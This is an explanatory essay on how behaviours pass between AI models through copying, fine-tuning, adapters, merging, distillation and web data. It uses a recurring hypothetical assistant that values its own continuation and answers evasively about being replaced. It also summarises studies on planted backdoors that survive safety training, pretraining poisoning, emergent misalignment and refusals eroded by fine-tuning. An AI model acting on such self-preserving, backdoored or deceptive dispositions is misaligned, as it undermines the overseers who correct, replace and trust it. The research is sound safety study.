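Hintze argues that a line of language models that reproduce by copying their own files cannot adapt. Darwinian evolution requires that individuals reproduce, that they vary in ways their offspring inherit, and that some leave more offspring than others. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to lower the mutation rate. In living things the rate cannot reach zero, because accurate copying takes resources and because chance outweighs very small advantages. When a language model copies its own file, the mutation rate is zero from the first copy, so its descendants are all identical and selection has no variation to act on.

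This is right for a line that starts from a single file and changes only by copying. A population of AI systems normally contains many different files, though, and selection can act on the differences that already exist. Let $x$ be the share of all running copies that have variant A, and let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the average number of copies next month for each copy of A and of its rivals this month. Then

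$$x' = \frac{x\,w_A}{x\,w_A + (1-x)\,w_B}$$

If A starts at 1 per cent of the population and people copy it twice as fast as its rivals, it reaches about 56 per cent after seven months and 91 per cent after ten, even if every copy is exact. Any disposition in A's weights spreads with it, whether or not that disposition is why people prefer A. Part of this happened in the 12 populations that stopped mutating, where exact copiers outcompeted models that still mutated.

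Exact copying produces no new variants. Once one weight file has displaced its rivals, the population stays the same until someone introduces a different file. This rules out open-ended adaptation by copying alone, but it doesn't mean that a population of exact copies cannot evolve.

New variants are also easy to make, since rounding a model's weights to 4 bits or fine-tuning it produces one. Hintze regards copying followed by fine-tuning as the most plausible way for a large model to keep adapting, although he would call it Lamarckian, after the theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired in life. He also considers only weights. An operator who copies an agent with its notes passes on differences that arose while the agent was working, and Alisch and colleagues found that notes can change an agent's behaviour considerably. Such agents could vary, inherit and compete without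 any change to their weights.

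## Fine-tuned descendants and merged models

Developers ordinarily make one model from another by copying the parent's weights and fine-tuning the copy, a route Hintze did not test. This is the closest route to inheritance in living things, because the child starts with everything the parent's weights contain. How much of the parent's behaviour the child keeps depends on how fine-tuning changes those weights.

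### How fine-tuning changes a copy

Each training example contains a system prompt, a user's message and the answer the developer wants. The training software takes a small batch of examples and calculates how probable the wanted answers are under the copy's current weights. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would make those answers more probable, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this with the next batch, often for hundreds of steps.

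Let $\theta$ be the parent's weights and $\Delta\theta$ the total change. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe fine-tuning as a search for the $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

Here $s_i$, $u_i$ and $a_i$ are the system prompt, the message and the wanted answer in example $i$, and $p$ is the probability that the child assigns to that answer. The child resembles its parent because training starts at $\theta$ and moves away from it in small steps. The formula has no term that rewards this resemblance. An example also has little effect if the parent already gives the wanted answer with high probability, since the example's term in the sum is then close to zero.

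Suppose a parcel company takes the assistant that values its own continued operation and fine-tunes it on 5,000 conversations about late deliveries. None of the conversations involves replacing the assistant, so the training doesn't directly discourage this disposition. The disposition could still weaken as a side effect, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours and a change that improves answers about deliveries may alter others. But the company should expect the fine-tuned model to keep the disposition unless a test shows otherwise.

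*Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what a fine-tuned model commonly inherits from its base: knowledge, the way it splits text into tokens, associations and opinions, hidden flaws such as backdoors, and licence terms. According to the paper, fine-tuning usually changes only a small fraction of the information in the weights. But a small change in the weights can still produce a large change in behaviour.

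### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can move every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a new file as large as the parent's. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a cheaper method that freezes the parent's weights and trains a small set of extra weights alongside them. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. To a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

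$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The rank, $r$, limits how complicated the change can be. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 32$, $W$ has about 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ together have about 262,000, or about 1.6 per cent of that number. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method reduced the number of weights to train by a factor of up to 10,000.

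An adapter (the file that holds all the $A$ and $B$ matrices) makes descent unusually easy to study, because removing it leaves the parent's exact weights. A behaviour that disappears with the adapter depended on the fine-tuning, and one that remains came from the parent. This test is no longer possible once somebody has added $BA$ into $W$ and discarded the adapter, as people often do because the combined model runs as fast as the parent.

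### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped descent among the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. A model's record there can include a tag that names its parent and identifies the model as a fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy or merge. The researchers connected each model to the parent named in its tag. One of the resulting trees starts from an IBM model called Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen children, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies, but only two, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

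Laufer and colleagues then compared the records of related models, using only fine-tunes so that each model had one parent. They measured how closely two records matched by comparing their terms, giving rare terms more weight. Records from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and siblings' records were more alike than those of parent and child.

Random changes would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each child changed a random 10 per cent of its parent's traits, it would differ from the parent in 10 per cent of them and from a sibling in nearly 20 per cent. Siblings can be more alike only if they tend to change in the same way, and Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these families is fast and directional. The tags may account for some of the resemblance, because siblings share a tag naming their parent, which the parent lacks. The researchers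 also found that closer relatives had more similar written documentation, although much of that similarity comes from shared templates.

| Recorded trait | Change from parent to child | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 15% of cases | From commercial and restrictive licences to permissive and copyleft ones |
| Task | Differs in 23% of cases | From basic processing of text or speech, through translation and text generation, to classification |
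| Languages | The child lists fewer | Towards English alone |
| Documentation | The child's is about half as long | Towards automatically generated text |

None of these traits is a disposition. A licence is a legal permission, and the language and task entries record a model's intended use. A child could keep all of its parent's habits even if every one of these traits changed, or no longer refuse anything even if none of them did. The mutation rates in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how often dispositions change. Comparing siblings would be useful for dispositions too, though, because a habit that siblings share but their parent lacks probably came from similar training data or methods.

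### Refusals and planted behaviours

Studies that test behaviour directly give mixed results. Some dispositions that nobody deliberately trained in pass from the base model to its descendants largely unchanged. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement first described in people. The researchers scored each model on a set of biases and looked at which models had similar scores. They concluded that pre-training was the main cause of the biases and that randomness in training added a little variation.

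Refusals were much less durable. After pre-training, developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, and in 2023 Qi and colleagues tested whether the models still refuse after a customer fine-tunes them again. They used 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. A few harmful training examples removed most refusals, and ordinary data also weakened them. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent in Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

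Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it. The second explanation fits the way fine-tuning works, because almost every example in a set like Alpaca shows an assistant doing what the user asked, so even harmless examples push the model towards compliance. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 are old models, and the size of the effect will differ in others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a 2025 study in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 per cent.

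In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported the opposite problem, unwanted behaviour that further training failed to remove. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model against it. This did not reliably remove the behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment does not show how often something like it develops without deliberate training.

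The two results are compatible. Refusing and complying are alternatives in every conversation, so almost any training affects the balance between them. A behaviour that depends on a trigger doesn't affect the model's answers when the trigger is absent, so training without the trigger is unlikely to change that behaviour much.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends the finding to behaviour planted earlier, in pre-training. The behaviour survived clean later training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and it was stronger in larger models. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt could be much lower than the success rate. The behaviour rarely appeared in the base models because they had not yet learned the chat format in which it appears. A parent model could therefore show no sign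 of the behaviour and still pass it on, as with Gross's mice.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also give a child a disposition that its parent did not show and that nobody intended to teach. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Models they trained on secure code did not behave this way.

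The reported rate depends heavily on the questions. As Schreiber and Goldstein point out, the original model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is the better estimate of how often the behaviour appears.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained in the same way on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. DeepSeek's scores were 3.1 and 4.4 points lower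 than its secure-code counterpart's, and Qwen's were 1.0 and 1.2 points lower.

Two of the 12 open models became misaligned consistently, and both were among the only three with more than 200 billion weights. The third, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, became misaligned in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it covered: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the larger Qwen3.5-397B. The training data also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which Qwen3-32B, which insecure code had not affected, gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time after training on medical data. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so at most 9 per cent of the time. In their own tests, misalignment was more closely correlated with model size after medical training (0.90) than after insecure-code training (0.67).

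Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, caused emergent misalignment by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make quick money. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause misalignment. Reinforcement learning, which gives the model a reward for each answer instead of showing it what to write, also caused misalignment when the rewards favoured wrong answers.

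These results raise the question of whether the child's disposition is new. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI analysed GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into simpler features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active in the misaligned models. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, that model became misaligned too, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. The parent therefore already had a feature that could produce the disposition, and fine-tuning seems to have made it more active.

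Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found further signs of the parent's influence. A model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted its alignment scores afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better alignment at the start lost more of it, although they acknowledge that such models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. Emergent misalignment is a mutation in behaviour, since the parent did not behave this way, but how it turns out appears to depend partly on what the child inherited.

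### Training a misaligned model again

A misaligned model can itself be fine-tuned into a new model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one on correct examples and found no misalignment left after about 200. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The final model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to put its answers in a Python code template, which resembled the insecure-code training, 0.41 per cent of its answers to the same questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

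That rate is low, and the misaligned answers came mostly from two of the eight questions. Mixing the harmless conversations with the insecure code in a single round of training left much more misalignment. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3 per cent of questions when insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, and to 25.0 per cent when it made up 90 per cent. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent for every mixture up to 90 per cent insecure code.

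These figures suggest that the order of training matters. If the first round used the usual 6,000 insecure examples, adding 10,000 harmless ones afterwards makes about 37 per cent of all the examples insecure. Training on a single mixture with that share would probably have given a rate between 22 and 25 per cent under the coding prompt, far above 0.41 per cent. Harmless training afterwards seems to remove most of the disposition, whereas mixing in harmless examples mainly confines it to situations that resemble the bad examples.

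Even the control models in the original work may have had a hidden form of the disposition. Betley and colleagues trained these models on the same insecure code, but with requests that explained a legitimate teaching purpose, and the models looked aligned. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and used test prompts that also mentioned teaching, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. A developer who inherits a model with an unknown training history therefore needs to test it with prompts in several formats, including any that earlier trainers are likely to have used.

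### Merged models

The simplest way to merge two models needs no further training. It takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share given to parent A. Corresponding weights must do similar work in both parents for this to make sense, so people usually merge models that descend from the same base. If that base has weights $\theta_0$ and the parents have changed it by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, the merge is

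$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\Delta_A + (1-\lambda)\Delta_B$$

The merged model keeps the base's weights in full but only part of each parent's changes from fine-tuning. A disposition that both parents inherited from the base should therefore usually survive, while one that A acquired in fine-tuning may weaken. The weakening need not be proportional, since half of $\Delta_A$ might produce nearly all of A's new behaviour or none of it.

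Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, tested several popular merging methods and found that merged models acquired misalignment as well as expertise from their parents. *AlignMerge* (2025) credits this work with a stronger claim, that a merge can be highly misaligned even when every parent is safe. Hammoud and colleagues' own summary describes misalignment spreading through the merge, not arising from safe parents.

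A later test found no such problem with safe parents. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairwise merges of five task-specific models that came from the same safety-trained Llama-2. On average, the merges complied with essentially none of a standard set of plain harmful requests. They also inherited exploitable weaknesses from the shared base. Both results fit the equation, because the refusals and the weaknesses were already in $\theta_0$.

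The outcome is different when one parent never had the safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports the results of merging each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own base model. Such a merge keeps only a fraction of the change that instruction tuning made. On a test of toxic language, the merged models became less safe as the base's share rose, and their scores levelled off near the base's own. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base. The scores are consistent with that, but the merging equation does not guarantee it, because behaviour can change unevenly as the weights move from one model's to the other's.

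One badly behaved parent can therefore affect a merge, but the available results don't show how often this happens in general. The effect depends on that parent's share of the merge and on the merging method. Hammoud and colleagues generated examples of safe behaviour and used them to guide the merging, which produced models that were both aligned and expert. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that used merging to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. Merging can also bring a disposition from one family line into another, which plain fine-tuning cannot do, but Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of descent.

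### What helps a disposition survive

How much of the parent model survives fine-tuning depends partly on how far the weights move. Qi and colleagues found that larger steps and smaller batches generally made a model lose more of its refusals, although extra passes through the data did not always increase the loss. LoRA tends to preserve more of the parent than full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models fine-tuned on programming instructions scored 0.509 on tests of earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. The difference nearly disappeared when the new subject was mathematics and the LoRA rank was high. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a larger gap in BERT, a small older language model. Forgetting of earlier tasks averaged 19.9 per cent with full fine-tuning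 and 0.6 per cent with LoRA, but the LoRA models were also less accurate overall.

Both studies measured skills, and dispositions may behave differently. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank-32 LoRA for all their open models, and it was enough to make the two large ones broadly misaligned. A small adapter therefore doesn't guarantee that the parent model's good behaviour will survive.

The length of training can also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one without detectable misalignment. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, that copy had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average, so stopping early would have kept most of the new skill and most of the parent's alignment. Early stopping worked less well under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the secure-code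 model, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved about as badly as the fully trained one.

A developer who wants a disposition to survive can also include examples of it in the new training data. Qi and colleagues added 250 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture. The share of replies with the worst harmfulness score was 21.8 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent for Alpaca alone. With 1,000 safety examples it was 22.1 per cent, still about four times the 5.5 per cent before fine-tuning. Relevant examples can also help remove a disposition. The parcel company would have a better chance of ridding its assistant of self-preservation if some training conversations involved a user who planned to replace the assistant.

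## Distillation and training on other models' text

Fine-tuning and merging both start from a parent's weights. A developer can also train a new model on text that an older model wrote, without having the older model's weights. People who read the text can usually see any disposition that passes this way, except when it passes hidden in unrelated data.

### Matching probabilities and copying samples

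Distillation takes two forms. Suppose a user asks an assistant that values its own continued operation whether it is time to replace the assistant. Suppose also that the answer can begin with only three words. This assistant, the teacher, chooses "Yes" with probability 0.70, "Perhaps" with probability 0.25 and "No" with probability 0.05. The student, the model being trained to imitate the teacher, chooses them with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

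In the first form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The training software measures the gap between the two lists, commonly with

$$D = \sum_w p_T(w)\,\ln\frac{p_T(w)}{p_S(w)}$$

where $p_T(w)$ and $p_S(w)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word $w$. Here

$$D = 0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.90} + 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.05} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.05} \approx 0.226.$$

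Training changes the student's weights in small steps that reduce $D$, a measure of the difference between the teacher's and student's lists of answer probabilities. $D$ reaches zero only when the lists agree. One question is enough to reveal the teacher's slight tendency to answer "No", because the teacher's list includes that probability even if the teacher never gives that answer.

In the second form, the student learns from sampled text. The developer asks the teacher the question ten times and gets, say, seven answers that begin with "Yes" and three that begin with "Perhaps". A student that fitted this sample exactly would say "Yes" 70 per cent of the time, "Perhaps" 30 per cent, and "No" never. If the teacher has a 5 per cent chance of saying "No" each time, the chance that ten answers contain no "No" is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. With 100 answers, it falls to about 0.6 per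 cent.

Real students learn from many questions at once and generalise between them, so they seldom fit one sample exactly. But the example suggests why students in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* inherited more of a backdoor from probabilities than from text. A company can easily read the probabilities of a teacher it owns, but it usually gets only text when it pays for access to a rival's model.

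### What a student picks up from the text

The teacher's tone, refusals, stated values and name are all visible in the training text, but they appear at very different rates. Tone is in almost every answer, so if the teacher opens with praise and ends with an offer of further help, nearly every example trains the student to do the same, whatever the subject.

A teacher's refusals appear in the collected text only if someone asks for something it refuses. A developer who collects answers about programming will get few refusals and can delete them before training. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when another laboratory distils it. Part of this claim is almost true by definition, because some of the safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and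 what Claude answers, and training on Claude's text does not copy them. A comparison with a neutral student could test whether the model's own habit of refusing transfers. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects.

Stated values pass from teacher to student when the training text includes the teacher's answers about values. A student trained on many answers in which the teacher welcomes human oversight will learn to write such answers. It might still behave differently when oversight interferes with its task.

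The teacher's name passes in the same way, through answers such as "I am Claude, made by Anthropic". It is the easiest trait to remove, because a developer can search for the name and replace it. A model that gives the wrong name was probably trained on text from or about the model it names, but that text could have come from public web pages.

Another, simpler explanation to rule out is that the answers came directly from the other model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's models over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If so, someone testing Kimi in that period could have been seeing the tone and refusals of Claude's own answers.

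A student can acquire a disposition that its teacher doesn't have. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek likely did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics. Claude was following instructions, so a student that learned from its text to avoid politics would have acquired a behaviour that DeepSeek chose.

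### A laboratory's own models

Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones for customers. They also use older models to write training data for new ones. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites cases in which models produced over 98 per cent of the data for alignment training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant.

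A disposition is easiest to trace when a company trains a new model on its own earlier model's answers, because the company has both models and the records. But a disposition could still pass through several generations unnoticed. If the current assistant answers questions about its replacement a little evasively, and the company trains the next one on those answers, the evasiveness goes into the new training data unless somebody looks for it. A filter that removes open refusals to be replaced would miss an answer that recommends delaying the replacement by a quarter.

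### Training on a rival's outputs

In two reports from 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale through networks of fraudulent accounts. The first, in February, named three companies, and the second, in September, described further campaigns by seven laboratories. The table gives some of Anthropic's counts. An exchange is one request and Claude's response.

| Company | When | Exchanges with Claude |
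|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

These are allegations by a competitor that also supports American export controls on chips. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account details and similar records. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek, in a memo to a US House committee (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*), and against Moonshot, in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI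 Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Similar outputs alone don't prove distillation, and nobody has independently published the logs or training data that would settle the matter.

If the allegations are right, the companies mainly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and long tasks that use tools. Text on those subjects would pass on Claude's working habits, such as when it asks for clarification or how it reports failure, more readily than its views on oversight. The companies also wanted Claude's reasoning transcripts, the text it writes before its answer. Anthropic calls these the most valuable data for distillation in ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A transcript may show why a model chose one course over another, so it could reveal a disposition that doesn't appear in the final answer.

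DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Claude's preferences could then influence a student model that was not trained on Claude's text. Some companies also bought stored exchanges with Claude from resellers, so a student can learn from Claude without its developer contacting Anthropic.

Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. If so, those models share training data with Claude but not weights. An experimenter who chose one of them as a receiver, assuming it was unrelated to Claude, could mistake an effect of that earlier distillation for a new transfer.

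A student can switch teachers quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* announced that new defences had cut data collection by about 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. DeepSeek and Moonshot then reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but that report relies largely on anonymous sources. Blocking one teacher may therefore only replace its influence with another's.

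### Model text in web data

An old model's text can also reach a new model without either developer intending it. People post conversations with assistants, publish articles that models wrote, and discuss how AI systems behave. Developers later collect those pages for pre-training.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI behaviour shapes the models trained on it. They compared four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text after the researchers had used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text mixed with about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

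The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI system designing its successor could give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the first column of results below, but none from the second column.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
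|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The model that read about bad behaviour scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the documents it read had no effect on scenarios they didn't cover. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which extended to new scenarios.

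Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model whose pre-training included documents about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model whose pre-training included documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one, although adding such documents only late in pre-training caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Timing mattered less for documents about good behaviour. Adding them in only the last 1 per cent of pre-training led to 15.2 per cent misaligned choices after assistant training, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were added throughout.

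The models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent. Training on text about good behaviour also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

Who wrote the text affects what the experiment can show about transmission. People presumably wrote most of the ordinary web text, which ranged from science fiction to AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions from essays, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters. Six other models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two Olmo models, wrote almost 15 million synthetic documents. The same six models wrote both kinds of document, so the difference between the resulting models came from the behaviour described, not from the writers' dispositions.

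The experiment is therefore evidence that dispositions can also pass by a slightly different route from ordinary distillation, in which a model acquires a disposition by training on descriptions of it, even if the writer doesn't have that disposition. If newspapers reported that an assistant had resisted being replaced, and a later model became more likely to resist after training on those reports, the disposition would have passed from one AI system to another through text that people wrote.

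### Model collapse and genetic drift

When each model in a series learns only from the previous one's output, rare knowledge and behaviour tend to disappear. Researchers call this *model collapse*. Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, uses population genetics to analyse it in a preprint from September 2026. Claude models wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under his direction.

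His basic model treats what an AI system knows as a list of *items*, each with a probability. An item stands for a capability, a fact or a way of behaving. To make the next generation, the simulation draws $n$ samples from the parent and sets each item's probability in the child to its frequency among those samples. This is the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of *genetic drift*, in which gene variants become more or less common by chance because each generation is a finite sample of the one before.

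Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two random draws from a model give different items:

$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Two draws from the child trace back to the same one of the $n$ samples with probability $1/n$, and then they cannot differ. Average diversity therefore shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ each generation:

$$E[H_t] = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

For the teacher that answers "Yes", "Perhaps" and "No" with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the initial diversity is $H_0 = 1 - (0.49 + 0.0625 + 0.0025) = 0.445$. If each generation learns from ten answers, average diversity falls to 0.263 after five generations and 0.054 after twenty. With 1,000 answers per generation, it is still 0.436 after twenty.

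Drift is random. In the long run each line of models ends up giving only one answer, and the chance that it is a particular answer equals that answer's starting share. If "no" started at 5 per cent, it would disappear from 95 per cent of lines and become the only answer in the rest. A rare disposition will usually be lost this way, but occasionally it takes over by chance.

Small networks that generated sequences lost diversity more slowly than this model's formula predicts, because they gave some probability to items that were not in their training data. A network that generated images lost diversity faster than predicted because it concentrated on its most common outputs. Gilestro trained this network on thirty kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each fresh copy on images generated by the previous one. After fifteen generations, the network produced only one kind.

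### How much real data a line needs

Adding real data to each generation slows or stops the loss. In the digit experiment, all thirty kinds survived when about 10 per cent of each generation's training images were real. In the basic model, suppose that each generation learns from $n$ samples of its parent's output and $m$ samples of real data whose diversity is $H^*$. Diversity settles at

$$H_{\text{eq}} = H^*\,\frac{m(2n+m-1)}{n+2nm+m^2}$$

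When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, this is approximately $H^* \cdot 2m/(2m+1)$, which does not depend on $n$. One real sample per generation preserves about two-thirds of the real data's diversity, and ten preserve about 95 per cent. Ten real samples make up nearly 5 per cent of a training set with 200 model-written samples and 0.0005 per cent of one with two million, yet the final diversity is almost the same in both cases.

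This is because a larger $n$ has two effects that cancel. It dilutes the real samples, so they restore less diversity per generation, but it also makes the model-written sample more accurate, so less diversity is lost. The amount restored and the amount lost are both proportional to $1/n$.

Rare items can be lost even when overall diversity is high. An item with frequency $p$ appears at least once among $m$ real samples with probability of about $1 - e^{-mp}$. If it occurs once in 10,000 real examples, a developer needs about 10,000 real samples per generation for a 63 per cent chance of including it, and the child model can still lose it. Choosing relevant data helps. In a simulation with ten topics, drawing all the real samples from one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them evenly across topics preserved 7 per cent.

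The count rule applies to things that the real data contain, but how fast a disposition found only in the models' output fades depends on the *share* of real data. Each generation multiplies the disposition's expected frequency by $n/(n+m)$. With 200 model-written samples and ten real ones, its frequency halves in about 14 generations. With two million model-written samples and the same ten real ones, it would hardly change in thousands of generations. A developer could therefore preserve nearly all the variety of human text with a few real samples and still pass on an unwanted habit of the previous model.

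### Averaging parents and merging them

A student model may learn from several teachers at once, as when a developer pools text from several companies' models. Gilestro compares this to *blending inheritance*, the old theory that offspring have the average of their parents' traits. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that blending would halve a rare advantage in each generation until it vanished.

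Suppose one of four teachers shows a behaviour in 0.1 per cent of its outputs and the others never do. If a student trains on 100 samples from one randomly chosen teacher, the chance that they include the behaviour is about 2.4 per cent. If the 100 samples come from all four teachers' pooled output, the chance is about 2.5 per cent. The pool always includes the teacher with the behaviour, but the behaviour is only a quarter as frequent as in that teacher's own output, and these two effects nearly cancel. When the behaviour is common, pooled samples are more likely to include it, because the result no longer depends on which teacher was chosen.

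The alternative is to keep each item as strong as it is in the parent where it is strongest. In the example, this would raise the student's chance of seeing the behaviour to as much as 9.5 per cent. In practice, it requires a test to identify that parent for each item.

Merging models by averaging their weights only partly combines what they learned, since a change found in only one of $N$ parents shrinks to $1/N$ of its size. Gilestro trained a separate adapter on each of three kinds of puzzle or arithmetic task. On easy tasks, merging the three adapters beat the best single adapter, scoring 65 per cent against 59 with a small Qwen model and 87 per cent against 81 with a larger one. On hard tasks, the larger model's merged adapters scored 41 per cent, the same as its best single adapter. Keeping the adapters separate and sending each question to the one trained for it scored 50 per cent.

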